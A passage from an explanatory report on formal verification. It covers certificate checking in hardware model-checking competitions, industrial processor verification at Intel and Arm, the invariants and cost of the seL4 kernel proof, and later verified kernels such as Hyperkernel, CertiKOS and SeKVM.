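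A witness therefore usually contains update logic as well as the invariant, so its size overstates the invariant's. Froleyks and colleagues measured the witness and the original circuit in gates, counting inputs, registers and AND-gates. Across all the witnesses from the 2024 competition, the geometric mean of the witness's size relative to the original was 1.74, and more than 80% of witnesses were less than twice the original's size. The ratio averaged 1.22 for Pavy, 1.48 for rIC3 and 2.62 for SuperCAR.

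The one exception was "largecounter", a problem with fewer than 2,000 gates for which SuperCAR produced a witness of more than 7 million. SuperCAR did not find a short invariant for this circuit, and one may not exist.

### What does checking cost, and what did it catch?

Certifaiger checked the 7-million-gate witness in under 900 seconds, about 30% less time than SuperCAR took to find it. Froleyks and colleagues found only a weak link between the size of a witness and the time it took to check. Two of Pavy's witnesses were 20% smaller than their circuits but were still among the hardest to check.

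Checking every certificate added 34% to rIC3's total time on the problems it solved, and between 2% and 66% for the other 2024 entries. In six cases, solving and checking together exceeded the one-hour solving limit by more than 5%. For five of these, a different model checker had found a witness for the same property that took less than 100 seconds to check. The same property can therefore have one invariant that is easy to check and another that is very hard to check.

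The organisers received 1,536 certificates in 2024 and rejected 44. Of these, 20 were supposed runs to a bad state from SuperCAR, and other model checkers had proved eight of those designs safe. Three more faulty runs came from fric3. The remaining 21 were witness circuits that failed one of the five checks. The property may still hold in these cases, but the circuit doesn't prove it. Before the competition, the organisers had tested the entries on many randomly generated circuits, and at first every model checker produced invalid certificates. The developers fixed most of the bugs that caused them before the competition began.

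In 2025 the bit-level tracks produced 992 proof certificates, of which nine were wrong, and 833 traces leading to a violation, of which 23 were wrong. Checking them took 33 hours of machine time, while solving took 900 hours. rIC3 had no invalid certificates in the bit-level safety track in either year.

The word-level tracks still accept proofs without certificates, so the 170 and 110 proofs in the table's last two rows depend on the correctness of rIC3 and Pono. Certificates were optional for liveness proofs (Biere, Froleyks and Preiner, 2025). The Computer Aided Verification conference has accepted *Liveness Proofs for Hardware Model Checking*, by Froleyks, Yu and others.

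### Does a larger design take longer?

The published competition results allow only a few rough comparisons between the size of a design and the difficulty of proving things about it, because the organisers' reports give no register counts. The problem files are public, so someone could count the registers and plot them against solving times.

The best comparisons come from designs with several properties, which the competition organisers split into one problem per property. *Challenging Certificates from Model Checking*, by Froleyks, Yu and Biere, lists rIC3's solving times for a small selection of 2024 problems. Judging by the problem names, properties 15 and 16 of one design took 0.64 and 13.89 seconds, a factor of about 22, and properties 23 and 6 of another took 9.88 and 35.16 seconds, a factor of about 3.6. Each pair has the same circuit and the same number of registers. However, model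 checkers first discard logic that cannot affect the property, so the relevant part of the circuit may be larger for one property than for another.

The gap is wider between designs. rIC3 proved a property of cv32e40x, an open-source processor core, in 6.64 seconds, while SuperCAR took roughly 20 minutes on "largecounter", which has fewer than 2,000 gates. The programs differ, and the processor property may concern only a small part of the core, but a small circuit can take longer to check than a property of a much larger one. This fits the view that structure matters more than size, though a handful of selected cases can't establish it.

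### Intel's Core i7: human invariants where pipelines interact

Chip companies, unlike the competition's organisers, want to find bugs early, while the design is still changing, and they can assign people to the problem. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) describes one of the largest verification projects at a chip company. The execution cluster, the part of a processor core that carries out computations, implements more than 2,700 microinstructions in the Core i7. Intel's team made formal verification the main method for checking this cluster before manufacture and dropped coverage-driven testing of it entirely.

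Testing can cover only a tiny fraction of arithmetic inputs, because a single operation on two 80-bit numbers has 2^160 possible inputs. A simulation of the full chip ran at 2 or 3 cycles per second, so all the cycles simulated on a large server farm equaled a few minutes of the real chip's running time.

The team mainly used symbolic simulation, which runs the circuit on variables instead of particular values, so the output is a formula covering all inputs at once. This suits a self-contained pipeline, where an instruction passes through a fixed number of stages and its result depends only on what happens during those few cycles. If the simulation starts from an unconstrained state, it covers the instruction wherever it occurs in a run of any length, without a search for an invariant. Kaivola and colleagues report that this method alone is enough to verify the vast majority of execution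 units in an Intel processor.

It worked less well for control logic, where pipelines depend on one another and the effect of an event can persist indefinitely. There the engineers wrote inductive invariants themselves. The team deliberately put the human verifier ahead of automation, because they often ran into problems too large for the tools and then needed to see where the computation had become stuck. (Bradley had not yet published IC3.)

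The team verified the cluster as a whole rather than its individual units, because clusters were the smallest parts with clean, documented interfaces. A proof about one cluster relies on assumptions about the signals that arrive from the others. The team's software turned each assumption into a check that ran during simulations of the full chip, and many of the assumptions needed correction.

The project took about 20 person-years, with five to eight people working at any time. The team was about the size of a testing team for this kind of cluster, or perhaps slightly larger. Three bugs still reached the first silicon, the lowest number for any cluster in the design. The work built on more than a decade of earlier verification of Intel's floating-point units, so another company could not expect to do the same with this little effort on its first attempt.

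### Arm's ISA-Formal: whole processors to a limited depth

In *End-to-End Verification of ARM Processors with ISA-Formal*, Reid, Chen and colleagues (2016) checked complete instruction pipelines, from simple three-stage microcontrollers to 64-bit processors that execute instructions out of order. They applied their method to eight Arm processors and found bugs in all of them that would have been hard to find by simulation.

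Each check begins with an empty pipeline. The model checker chooses any sequence of instructions for a number of cycles, followed by one instruction of a particular kind, such as an addition. An abstraction function, which engineers write for each processor, extracts the contents of the programmer-visible registers just before and just after that last instruction. The model checker then checks whether the change matches Arm's specification. Checking an addition tests both the arithmetic and the logic that passes results between instructions still in progress. In one unreleased processor, the shortest sequence that exposed a bug in this forwarding logic was five instructions long.

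These are bounded checks, and Reid and colleagues say they would need invariants about the processor to go further. So in 2016, years after IC3 appeared, Arm's engineers still did not have unbounded proofs for whole pipelines. They considered theorem proving powerful but doubted they could hire enough experts for it, and preferred methods that use more computer time.

Arm's engineers split the task by instruction to make it manageable. The architecture for Arm's microcontrollers has 384 instruction encodings and the one for its larger processors has 1,280, so a full check consists of thousands of small properties that can be checked independently on hundreds of machines. Arm's tools translate the official architecture manuals into properties automatically, so engineers don't have to write out a specification of more than 2,500 pages by hand. The split also helps engineers locate faults, because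 if every branch instruction fails its check, for example, the fault is unlikely to be in the adder.

Reid and colleagues could not use other common simplifications. Engineers checking a design above the level of its final code can replace a complicated block, such as a multiplier, with an unspecified function and check only that the right values go in and come out. Reid and colleagues checked the code from which the chip is made, and in an efficient processor that code seldom divides into blocks that match the specification. Their checks also left out exception handling, instruction fetching and memory management, which would need separate verification.

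Engineers can reduce the complexity of verifying a single block before running the tool. Agrawal's *Formal verification of Macro-op cache for Arm Cortex-A77, and its successor CPU* describes doing this for a new cache in the instruction fetch unit, where formal verification supplemented Arm's other verification of the block.

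## How was the seL4 kernel proved, and what do its invariants say?

The team that built seL4 wrote more than 150 invariants by hand and proved in Isabelle/HOL that every kernel operation preserves all of them. The resulting theorem is that the kernel's C code behaves only in ways that a mathematical specification allows. The team finished the proof on 29 July 2009.

The proof treats memory as a function from 32-bit addresses to bytes, so a single state has about 34 billion bits. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues chose interactive proof in *seL4* (2009) partly because, unlike model checking, it isn't limited to finite state spaces that a program can search.

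### Microkernels and capabilities

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's privileged mode, where it has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a bug there can damage anything else on the machine. A microkernel keeps only the functions that cannot work outside it. File systems, network software and device drivers run as ordinary processes, and the kernel isolates them from one another. According to Heiser's *seL4* (2026), mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. In 2009 the seL4 microkernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. It provides threads, address spaces, message passing and interrupt handling, and very little else.

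A program on seL4 can do almost nothing without a capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a kernel object and the rights its holder has over it. Kernel objects include page tables, thread control blocks (which store a thread's state), and endpoints (through which threads exchange messages). The kernel keeps capabilities in slots in its own memory, where programs cannot edit them. Five of the kernel's six system calls require a capability, and the sixth only lets a thread give up the processor.

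Capabilities also control free memory. When the system starts, the kernel gives the first process capabilities to all the memory it doesn't need itself. These are called "untyped" capabilities because the memory has no purpose yet. To create a thread, a process retypes part of an untyped region into a thread control block and receives a capability to the new object. It can derive further capabilities from that one, with the same rights or fewer, hand them to other processes, and revoke them later. The kernel records which capability came from which in the capability derivation tree.

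### Three descriptions of one kernel

The 2009 proof connects three descriptions of the kernel, all expressed in Isabelle/HOL. The abstract specification describes what every system call does but not how the kernel does it. The executable specification fixes the algorithms and data structures, and a tool generates it from a Haskell prototype. The third description is the C code, which another tool translates into Isabelle according to a formal definition of what C programs mean.

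The scheduler, which decides which thread runs next, shows how the three levels differ. In the abstract specification it may pick any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread. In the executable specification it searches a set of queues, one per priority, and takes the first thread that can run. In C, those queues are chains of pointers. Similarly, the capability derivation tree is a mathematical tree in the abstract specification and a doubly linked list at the lower levels.

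| Description | Source lines | Lines in Isabelle | Invariants proved | Proof lines linking it to the description above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | none | 4,900 | about 75 | none |
| Executable specification | 5,700 (Haskell) | 13,000 | about 80 | 110,000 |
| C code | 8,700 | 15,000 | 0 | 55,000 |

Each link is a refinement proof, which shows that the higher description allows every behaviour of the lower one. The team proved this for runs of any length using a one-step argument called forward simulation. They defined a relation that matches lower-level states with higher-level ones, for example a pointer chain with the list it represents. They showed that whenever states s and σ match and the lower system steps from s to s′, the higher system can step from σ to some σ′ that matches s′. It follows by induction on the number of steps that, starting from matching states,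 every run of the C code has a matching run of the abstract specification.

The proof also covers steps taken by programs running on top of the kernel. It allows a user program to change any memory it has access to in any way, so the theorem holds even if the program is buggy or malicious.

### From C to binary

The 2009 theorem covers the kernel only down to its C code, so it assumes the compiler translates that code correctly. Later work removed most of this assumption. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes a tool that takes the compiled binary, works out the meaning of each function from a formal model of Arm's instruction set, and compares it with the meaning of the corresponding C function. SMT solvers, which extend SAT solvers to arithmetic and memory, check that the two meanings match, though loops also need a separate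 induction.

When the team compiled the kernel with modest optimisation, the comparison succeeded for every function that the original proof covered. With the stronger optimisation that seL4 normally uses, it succeeded for 214 of 266 functions in 2014. Memory invariants from the earlier proof also helped with the comparison. Kernel code deliberately breaks some rules of the C standard, for instance by turning integers into pointers, and the invariants supply facts that the standard no longer guarantees.

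### Integrity, availability and confidentiality

Correct C code is only as good as the specification it follows. The team therefore proved security properties of the abstract specification:

- Integrity: a program cannot change anything without authority to do so.
- Confidentiality: a program cannot learn anything without authority to do so.
- Availability: an unauthorised program cannot deny others the memory and processor time that the kernel manages.

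A related property, authority confinement, means that no program can gain or pass on rights without permission. Integrity and confidentiality together isolate programs from each other. Isolated programs cannot take each other's memory, so availability of memory follows from these two properties. Guarantees about time need a separate analysis of how long kernel calls can take.

Klein and colleagues estimate that working on the abstract specification cut the effort for these proofs by at least a factor of ten. Refinement then carries over to the code any property of the form "if P holds before an operation, Q holds after it", which includes integrity. Confidentiality is harder because refinement does not always preserve it. For example, a specification might let the scheduler pick any thread. The choices it allows don't depend on secrets, but an implementation could still choose according to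 a secret and so leak it. The team had to use a version of confidentiality that refinement preserves. They also had to describe more exactly which memory each program can access, because the original model was too loose to separate one program from another. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues report the resulting proof for 8,830 lines of C.

### Where the invariants enter

The one-step requirement of forward simulation is false for many states that the kernel can never reach. For example, each thread control block has a flag that shows whether the thread is in a scheduler queue. If the flag is set, the C function that changes a thread's priority removes the thread from the queue for its old priority and adds it to the queue for the new one. If the flag were set but the thread weren't in the queue, the function would unlink the thread from a list it doesn't belong to and could corrupt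 the kernel's memory. The abstract specification has no queues and no step that matches this.

To exclude such states, the team needed an invariant, roughly "the flag is set exactly when the thread is in the queue for its priority". They proved the invariants separately, and the refinement proof assumes that every step starts from a state that satisfies them. The hardware proofs divide the work in the same way, but here one step of the transition relation is a complete kernel call.

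The team stated these facts as Hoare triples. The triple {P} f {Q} means that if P is true when the function f starts, Q is true when f finishes. The basic obligation for an invariant I is {I} f {I}, often with extra preconditions. Cock, Klein and Sewell (2008) built the logic for these proofs so that several people could work largely independently on one proof.

An invariant has to hold before and after each kernel call, but it may fail in between. After the priority function moves the thread to its new queue, the thread control block still contains the old priority. The function's last line updates the priority and makes the invariant true again. If an interrupt handler ran just before that line, it would start in a state that its proof doesn't cover.

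To prove even a simple invariant about a queue, the team must show that the scheduler's functions keep the queue intact and that no other kernel function damages it by writing to the wrong address. Klein and colleagues say that about 80% of the properties they proved concern preserving invariants.

### Four kinds of invariant

The low-level memory invariants are the simplest. No kernel object sits at address 0, each object's address is a multiple of its size, and no two objects overlap.

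Typing invariants concern what references point to. For example, if a slot contains a capability to a thread, that capability must point to a thread control block. These invariants are stronger than the type rules of an ordinary programming language because they also limit the values that some fields may take. Isabelle can prove automatically that most of the kernel's code preserves them. The hard cases are deleting an object and retyping memory, the two operations that change what a piece of memory is.

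Data structure invariants rule out malformed lists and trees. In a doubly linked list, the next element's back pointer must point to the current element, and other lists must end properly. These invariants are easy to state, but the code temporarily violates them every time it updates a list.

Most of the effort went into algorithmic invariants, which are specific to how seL4 works. Some are short, such as "only the idle thread is in the idle state". Others connect distant parts of memory. For example, if a capability to reply to a thread exists anywhere, that thread must be waiting for a reply. A symmetry rule also requires that if object x refers to object y, then y holds a reference that leads back to x, directly or through other objects.

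### A worked example: swapping two capabilities

*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a short theorem from the seL4 proof about an operation that swaps the contents of two capability slots. The theorem's invariant, called `valid_objs` in the proof scripts, requires every kernel object to be well formed and every reference in it to point to an existing object of the right type.

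Suppose slot a contains capability c and slot b contains capability d. After the swap, a contains d and b contains c. The theorem has these preconditions:

1. `valid_objs` is true.
2. Both c and d are valid, so each refers to an existing object of the type it names.
3. Slot b may hold c, and slot a may hold d.

The conclusion is that `valid_objs` still holds after the swap. Condition 3 matters because a thread control block contains some slots that accept only certain capabilities, such as the slot for replying to another thread. If a swap put a page table capability in that slot, the thread control block would be malformed even though the capability itself was valid.

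In the kernel's abstract specification, the swap writes c into b, writes d into a, and then updates the derivation tree. The proof works backwards through these steps, deriving at each point what must already be true for the rest to succeed.

The tree update does not change any object, so it preserves `valid_objs`. The step just before it writes d into a. An earlier lemma, `set_cap_valid_objs`, shows that writing a capability into a slot preserves `valid_objs` if the capability is valid and the slot may hold it. So just before this write, `valid_objs` must be true, d must be valid, and a must be allowed to hold d.

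The first write, of c into b, must keep all three true. The same lemma gives `valid_objs`, using the assumptions that c is valid and b may hold it. Capability d is still valid because writing to a slot doesn't delete objects or change their types. Slot a may still hold d because the write doesn't change what kind of slot a is or the state of the thread it belongs to. Everything left to show is a precondition of the theorem, so the proof is complete.

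In three steps, the human-written Isabelle proof expands the definition of the swap, repeatedly applies simplification and a tactic (a small proof program) called `wp`, for "weakest precondition", and closes the proof. It is short because most of the reasoning is in the earlier lemma and the tactic. The proof of any function that performs a swap must still establish the preconditions by showing that the capabilities are valid and suit their new slots.

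### The derivation tree and the reuse of memory

The swap must also preserve the invariants about the derivation tree. Suppose slot a holds an untyped capability U, and a process has used part of U's region to create a thread. The capability to that thread is U's child in the tree. Slot b holds an unrelated capability with no children. If the kernel swapped the contents of a and b but not their places in the tree, U would appear to have no children, and the unrelated capability would appear to be the parent of the thread capability.

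That mistake would be dangerous because the kernel uses the tree to decide when it can reuse memory. Searching the whole of memory for references to an old object would be slow, so seL4 only checks that the untyped capability has no children, which takes a pointer comparison. Klein and colleagues explain why this is enough with a chain of invariants, which they simplify as follows:

1. If an object is live, meaning that it contains references to other objects, a capability to it exists somewhere.
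2. If one untyped capability covers part of the region of another, it is a descendant of that other capability in the tree.
3. If a capability points to an object inside the region of an untyped capability, it is a descendant of that untyped capability.

Suppose U has no children. If its region contained a live object, a capability to that object would exist by invariant 1 and would be a descendant of U by invariant 3. U has no descendants, so no object in the region is live. By the symmetry rule, if an object elsewhere referred to an object in the region, the latter would contain a reference back, which only a live object can. So nothing outside refers into the region, and the kernel can reuse it without leaving dangling references. Invariant 2 rules out another process holding an untyped capability to the same memory and creating its own objects there.

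The invariant `valid_objs` is therefore true but not inductive on its own. A state can satisfy it, with every object well formed, even though U has no children and its region still contains a thread that other objects refer to. Reusing U's memory then leads to a state that violates `valid_objs`. The first state is a counterexample to induction, like 5 in the example of the counter, and the derivation invariants exclude it. They must be inductive too, so the team also had to prove that reusing the memory preserves them. Klein and colleagues say that deletion and retyping are the main reason for many of the kernel's other invariants.

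### Design choices that kept the invariants manageable

The designers of seL4 changed the kernel to make the proof easier. Their most unusual choice was to give the kernel no heap, the pool from which programs normally take memory as they need it. The kernel creates an object only when a process explicitly supplies the untyped memory for it. The team had to prove that each new object fits inside its region and overlaps no other object. User processes decide how to share out memory, so the team did not have to prove that any policy for doing so is sensible. The kernel also cannot run out of memory in the middle of an operation, and a process can't exhaust another's share.

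Interrupts were a second concern, because if they could arrive anywhere in the kernel's code, every interrupt handler would have to cope with half-finished updates. seL4 runs with interrupts mostly disabled and looks for them only at a few chosen points in long operations, such as deleting an object. If it finds one, it leaves the operation, handles the interrupt and restarts the operation from the beginning, including its checks. The kernel stores any progress in the object or in the last capability to it, so that the state is consistent at every such point.

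The 2009 proof also assumes a single processor core. With several cores, another core could change kernel memory between any two instructions. The team left that case for later work, and other kernel projects have handled it in different ways.

Three smaller choices also helped:

- Most kernel calls first check their arguments without changing anything, and then carry out an operation that cannot fail. The checking phase is easy to verify, as it leaves the kernel's state alone, and the kernel never has to undo half an operation.
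- The kernel has little top-level global state: five arrays, two integers and four pointers. It reaches everything else through capabilities or page tables.
- Device drivers run as ordinary processes, apart from a simple timer driver. The proof therefore doesn't need invariants for network cards or disks.

These restrictions did not make seL4 slow. An optimised C version sent a message in 224 processor cycles, compared with 206 for a related kernel that used hand-written assembly code. The 2009 proof did not cover this version, but the team verified it later. The proof for its 287 lines of C was 5,913 lines long and took about five person-months.

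### What the proof cost

The proof took about 20 person-years, the figure given by He and colleagues. Heiser gives 11, which excludes reusable frameworks. Klein and colleagues' breakdown accounts for the difference.

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and building the kernel, including the Haskell prototype | 2.2 |
| Reusable frameworks, proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Proof linking the abstract and executable specifications | 8 |
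| Proof linking the executable specification and the C code | just under 3 |

The last three rows add up to the 20 person-years, and the last two to the 11. Invariants took 80% of the effort for the link between the two specifications, or about 6.4 person-years, which is nearly 60% of the 11. This is a minimum, because the team also proved a few extra invariants to justify optimisations in the C code. Klein and colleagues expected verifying a similar new kernel with the same methods to take 6 person-years.

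The proof had 200,000 lines in 2009, including libraries and generated proofs, or about 23 for each line of C. By 2014 the proof and specifications together had 480,000 lines, and Heiser now puts the proof at well over a million. Much of this growth comes from new properties, features and processor architectures, so it is a poor measure of the effort needed to prove the original theorem.

Students' projects and a port to another processor had found 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest. Verification found another 144, mostly simple slips such as typing errors, because the algorithms had already passed the earlier stage. That stage had led to about 500 changes to the two specifications, half of them related to bugs. Some of these bugs were side effects that broke a global invariant in the middle of an operation.

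Later changes to the kernel also show that the number of lines isn't a good guide to verification effort. A new system call that combined several existing ones took a day to design and write, and less than a week to verify. Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces modified 12% of the Haskell code, added another 37%, and took 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify. Reply capabilities, which a receiving thread uses once to answer a message, changed less than 5% of the code but took about one person-year to verify.

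The kernel creates and deletes reply capabilities while sending messages. Before reply capabilities were added, only a few carefully controlled operations had created or deleted capabilities, and many invariants depended on this. Some properties that the new code needed turned out to be false, so the team had to change existing invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel, even though the code change was small.

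### Does effort grow with the square of size?

Heiser argues that a verified kernel should be small because verification effort grows quadratically with the size of the specification. If engineers could split a specification of size n into k independent modules, the effort would fall from n² to k × (n/k)² = n²/k. Heiser calls this estimate highly optimistic, since the modules' specifications would probably total more than n. He adds that a minimal kernel leaves little room for such a split because its functions depend heavily on one another.

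Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification*, found that the length of a proof consistently grows roughly with the square of the length of the statement it proves. The study covered 15,018 lemmas with about 215,000 lines of proof, from seL4 and the two largest software verification projects in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public collection of Isabelle proofs. It measured lines of proof for individual lemmas, not working time or whole systems. The results support the idea that larger statements take disproportionately more effort to prove, but they don't provide a formula for predicting the person-years a new kernel would need.

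Another reason the effort of verifying a whole kernel might grow quadratically with its size is that every operation must preserve every invariant. If a kernel's features double, and each brings its own operations and invariants, the number of operation-invariant pairs to check roughly quadruples. Klein and colleagues saw something like this when they added page tables, since the new invariants had to hold across the whole kernel. Many pairs are trivial to check, though, because the operation doesn't touch the invariant's data.

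Either way, the size of the specification or the invariants matters, not the number of bits in a state. For example, doubling the size of an untyped region adds no lines to the derivation invariants.

### Which versions have a proof today?

A theorem about seL4 applies to a particular configuration, meaning a processor architecture, a platform and a choice of features. McInerney (*seL4 verification*, seL4 Summit 2024) counted 18 verified configurations out of 32. He works at Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the original verification.

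The original proofs are for 32-bit Arm processors and cover functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality and the binary. Trustworthy Systems' archived project page, *L4.Verified*, describes how the team later extended the verification to other platforms, including Intel's 64-bit processors and Arm's extensions for virtual machines. Heiser wrote in March 2026 that the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm was still in progress. Proofcraft has since finished it, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*, so the C code for that architecture now has proofs of functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality.

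The largest remaining project is the mixed-criticality version, or MCS, for systems that run safety-critical tasks alongside less important ones. MCS treats processor time as a resource, much as seL4 already treats memory. A thread needs a scheduling context, a new kernel object that limits how much time the thread can use in each period. McInerney puts the extra code at only about 15%, but MCS introduces new kernel objects and system calls, lengthens many existing functions, and changes existing invariants.

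One of the new invariants is needed to show that a loop terminates. A scheduling context holds a list of future allowances of processor time, and the first must be at least twice the longest time that a kernel call can take. If it is smaller, the kernel merges it with the next one, and repeats this until the total is large enough. The loop finishes only if all the allowances together reach that minimum, so the team had to prove, for the whole system, that every scheduling context has a budget at least that large.

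By 2024 Proofcraft had completed the invariants of the abstract specification for MCS and was working on refinement. Heiser expected the verification to finish in 2027. The functional correctness proof of MCS is already complete for the first architecture, 64-bit RISC-V, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), dated 22 July. The proof for 64-bit Arm was still under way. All these proofs are for a single core.

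## What did other verified kernels change to make the proof cheaper?

Later projects made kernel proofs easier mainly by changing what they had to prove. Some restricted the kernel's interface until a solver could do the proof. Others split the kernel into thin layers, verified only the part that protects everything else, or moved to a language whose compiler rules out many errors. Most of these changes also meant less functionality or a narrower theorem.

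### Calls with a fixed number of steps

Hyperkernel, from the University of Washington, went furthest in restricting the interface. Nelson, Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues (2017) started from xv6, a small Unix-like teaching system, and redesigned its interface into 50 system calls and other entry points that Z3, an SMT solver, could verify without a hand-written proof.

They required every call to finish within a small, fixed number of steps, regardless of the size of the kernel's tables. The kernel can still manage any number of pages or open files, as long as each call touches only a few of them.

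The rule matters because the verifier follows every branch of a call's code and unrolls every loop to produce a formula for everything the call can do. A loop over a whole table makes the formula grow with the table, and unrolling a loop with no limit never ends. As in the seL4 proof, one whole call is one step of the transition relation, so the guarantee still covers runs of any length.

### A worked example: copying a file descriptor

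A Unix process refers to its open files by file descriptors, small numbers that index slots in a table. The call `dup(oldfd)` creates a second descriptor for the same file. POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, requires the new descriptor to be the lowest unused number, so the kernel has to search the table from slot 0.

When a loop searches a table T of N slots for the first unused one, a result r is correct if T[r] is unused and T[j] is in use for every j < r. A person proving this by hand would supply the loop invariant "every slot below the loop index i is in use", and the proof would then hold for every N. Without that invariant, a solver has to consider N + 1 outcomes, because the search can stop at any slot or find the table full. A table of 16 slots has only 17 outcomes, but a similar search for a free page among 8,192 has 8,193, and the longest involves 8,192 comparisons.

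Hyperkernel replaces the call with `dup(oldfd, newfd)`, in which the caller chooses the new number. The kernel makes four checks:

1. `oldfd` is a valid index.
2. The slot at `oldfd` refers to an open file, f.
3. `newfd` is a valid index.
4. The slot at `newfd` is unused.

If a check fails, the call returns an error and leaves the state unchanged. Otherwise the kernel makes slot `newfd` refer to f and adds 1 to both the process's descriptor count and f's reference count. The length of the formula for this call does not depend on the number of slots in the table.

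The call must also preserve the invariant that each file's reference count equals the number of slots, across all processes, that refer to the file. The call adds one slot that refers to f and raises f's count by 1. No other file's references or count change, because the slot at `newfd` was unused. Without the fourth check, the call could overwrite a reference to another file and leave that file's count one too high, and the kernel would then never treat that file as unused.

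A library in the user's process can still search for the lowest number and pass it to the kernel. If the library gets it wrong, the call fails or the process receives a number it didn't want, but other processes are safe. Certificates in hardware model checking divide the work in a similar way. However, the proof no longer guarantees the POSIX rule about the lowest number.

Nelson and colleagues used the same idea throughout the kernel. To allocate memory, a process names a page and the kernel checks that it is free. The kernel keeps a linked list of free pages, but only as a suggestion, so the proof doesn't need to show that the list is complete. Freeing all of a dead process's pages at once would need a loop, so other processes free them one page per call. The kernel releases the dead process's ID only when that process's counts of pages, descriptors and children are all zero.

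### What Hyperkernel cost

People still wrote Hyperkernel's 1,264 lines of invariants and specifications, about one line for every six lines of the kernel. Z3 checked them against the code in about 15 minutes on a desktop processor. The Hyperkernel repository's README gives roughly 30 minutes on the same type of processor, after the developers had added more lemmas.

Nelson and colleagues raised the maximum number of pages by a factor of 100 and saw no noticeable increase in checking time. This is direct evidence that a proof need not take longer to check when a kernel has more state, although it comes from varying one parameter of a kernel designed to have this property.

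The way an invariant was written also affected how hard it was to prove. One rule requires each process to have its own top-level page table. To express this, the verifier uses a second map, from each page back to its owner, and requires that going from a process to its page table and back always returns the same process. This formula concerns only one process at a time. The more obvious formula compares every pair of processes and requires any two with the same page table to be the same process, but solvers handled it badly.

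Reference counts needed a similar change because a solver cannot easily count the elements of a set. For each file, the verifier keeps an ordering of the slots in which exactly the first k refer to the file, where k is the file's reference count. After `dup`, moving the new slot into position k + 1 restores the property.

Hyperkernel took several researchers about a year, during which they went through three designs. Once the verifier and its libraries were in place, one of them could verify a new system call within an hour. But Hyperkernel has no threads, shared pages or Unix permissions, and it runs on a single core. Complex Unix calls such as `fork`, which duplicates a process, became library code outside the proof. The proof covers the compiler's intermediate code but not the final binary or the kernel's start-up code.

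In a 2018 post to the seL4 mailing list, a seL4 developer who had reviewed the Hyperkernel paper called the automation impressive but described Hyperkernel as a toy system compared with seL4. Nelson and colleagues themselves expected that the method would probably not scale to an existing kernel without a redesign. seL4 would be a poor fit because revoking a capability means visiting all its descendants, and their number has no fixed limit.

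### Can the method work on systems designed for other proofs?

Members of the same group then tried the approach on two systems not designed for it, Komodo and a single-core version of the kernel CertiKOS (Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues, 2019, *Scaling symbolic evaluation for automated verification of systems code with Serval*). Their developers had originally verified Komodo with Dafny and CertiKOS with Coq, tools that need far more human input.

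Serval is a framework for building verifiers. A developer writes an interpreter, a program that executes machine instructions one by one. Serval runs it symbolically, much as Intel's engineers ran their circuits, to get a formula for everything the machine code can do. The Serval team used it to verify CertiKOS and Komodo, two security monitors that do little more than keep other programs apart. Every call in both systems already ran for a bounded number of steps, so the team changed parts of the interfaces and code but did not have to start again.

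Even with finite calls, none of the proofs that the two monitors match their specifications finished until the team added optimisations based on knowledge of how such programs behave. For example, suppose a program continues at instruction 4 if a number is negative and at instruction 2 otherwise. The verifier may merge the two cases and record the next instruction as "4 or 2, depending on the number". Looking up that instruction can then make it consider every instruction in the program. One of Serval's optimisations splits the position back into 2 and 4, so the verifier follows only the paths that can occur.

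Serval gives up some generality to reduce proof effort. It can't handle concurrent code, and its logic is too limited for some properties provable in Coq, including some about runs of unlimited length.

### Many thin layers

CertiKOS, a kernel from Yale, has a hand-written proof in Coq, but its developers organised the work differently from seL4's. They split the code and proofs into more than 30 small layers, each adding one feature, according to Reid's (2019) notes on the main paper. For instance, a layer that allocates memory gives the layers above it a simple specification of what allocation does, so proofs about process creation can use that specification and ignore the underlying tables.

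In principle this reduces the number of operation-invariant pairs to check. If 30 features each had one operation and one invariant, a kernel without internal boundaries would have 900 pairs. If each invariant concerned only data that its own layer could change, only 30 pairs would need a nontrivial proof. Actual kernels fall between these extremes because features share data. seL4 is hard to layer. Lewis (2024), in *seL4 Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification*, says that it isn't modular because it is a microkernel built for speed.

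The CertiKOS proof also covers lower-level code than seL4's original proof. Its developers adapted CompCert, a verified C compiler, to extend their results to the compiled assembly code. They also verified the kernel's own assembly and start-up code.

The multicore version of CertiKOS has 6,500 lines of C and assembly, according to *CertiKOS* (2017), a talk abstract from the programming languages conference PLDI. Estimates of the effort range from two to three person-years. The higher estimate may include a year spent on an earlier single-core kernel.

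### A small core beneath a large hypervisor

KVM is the part of Linux that lets one computer run several virtual machines. KVM and the rest of Linux together have more than two million lines of code, far more than any team has verified. SeKVM's developers moved the code that protects virtual machines from one another into a small core so that they did not have to verify everything. The core runs at a more privileged level of the Arm processor than the rest of KVM and controls access to memory.

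*A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor* (2021) reports a Coq proof that, with only modest changes to KVM, the hypervisor protects the confidentiality and integrity of virtual machines' data. The proof doesn't need a model of how most of Linux works because a verified core restricts the effects of the large, unverified part, whatever that part tries to do. seL4's proof needs no model of user programs for much the same reason.

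According to Reid's notes on this paper, the core has 3,800 lines of code, plus a separately verified cryptography library. The specifications and proofs have 32,700 lines and took two person-years. The theorem guarantees less than functional correctness for the whole hypervisor. It doesn't cover availability, so a bug in Linux could still stop a virtual machine from running. It also assumes that the system starts in a good state and that virtual machines don't deliberately give away their own data.

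### Rust kernels and verified memory management

Some projects automate only part of the proof. Programmers state what each function requires and guarantees, add loop invariants and hints, and leave the remaining reasoning to a solver. The Ironclad project used Dafny this way to verify applications together with the operating system beneath them. Nelson and colleagues report in the Serval paper that Ironclad took three person-years and 4.8 lines of proof per line of code, compared with 20 lines for seL4.

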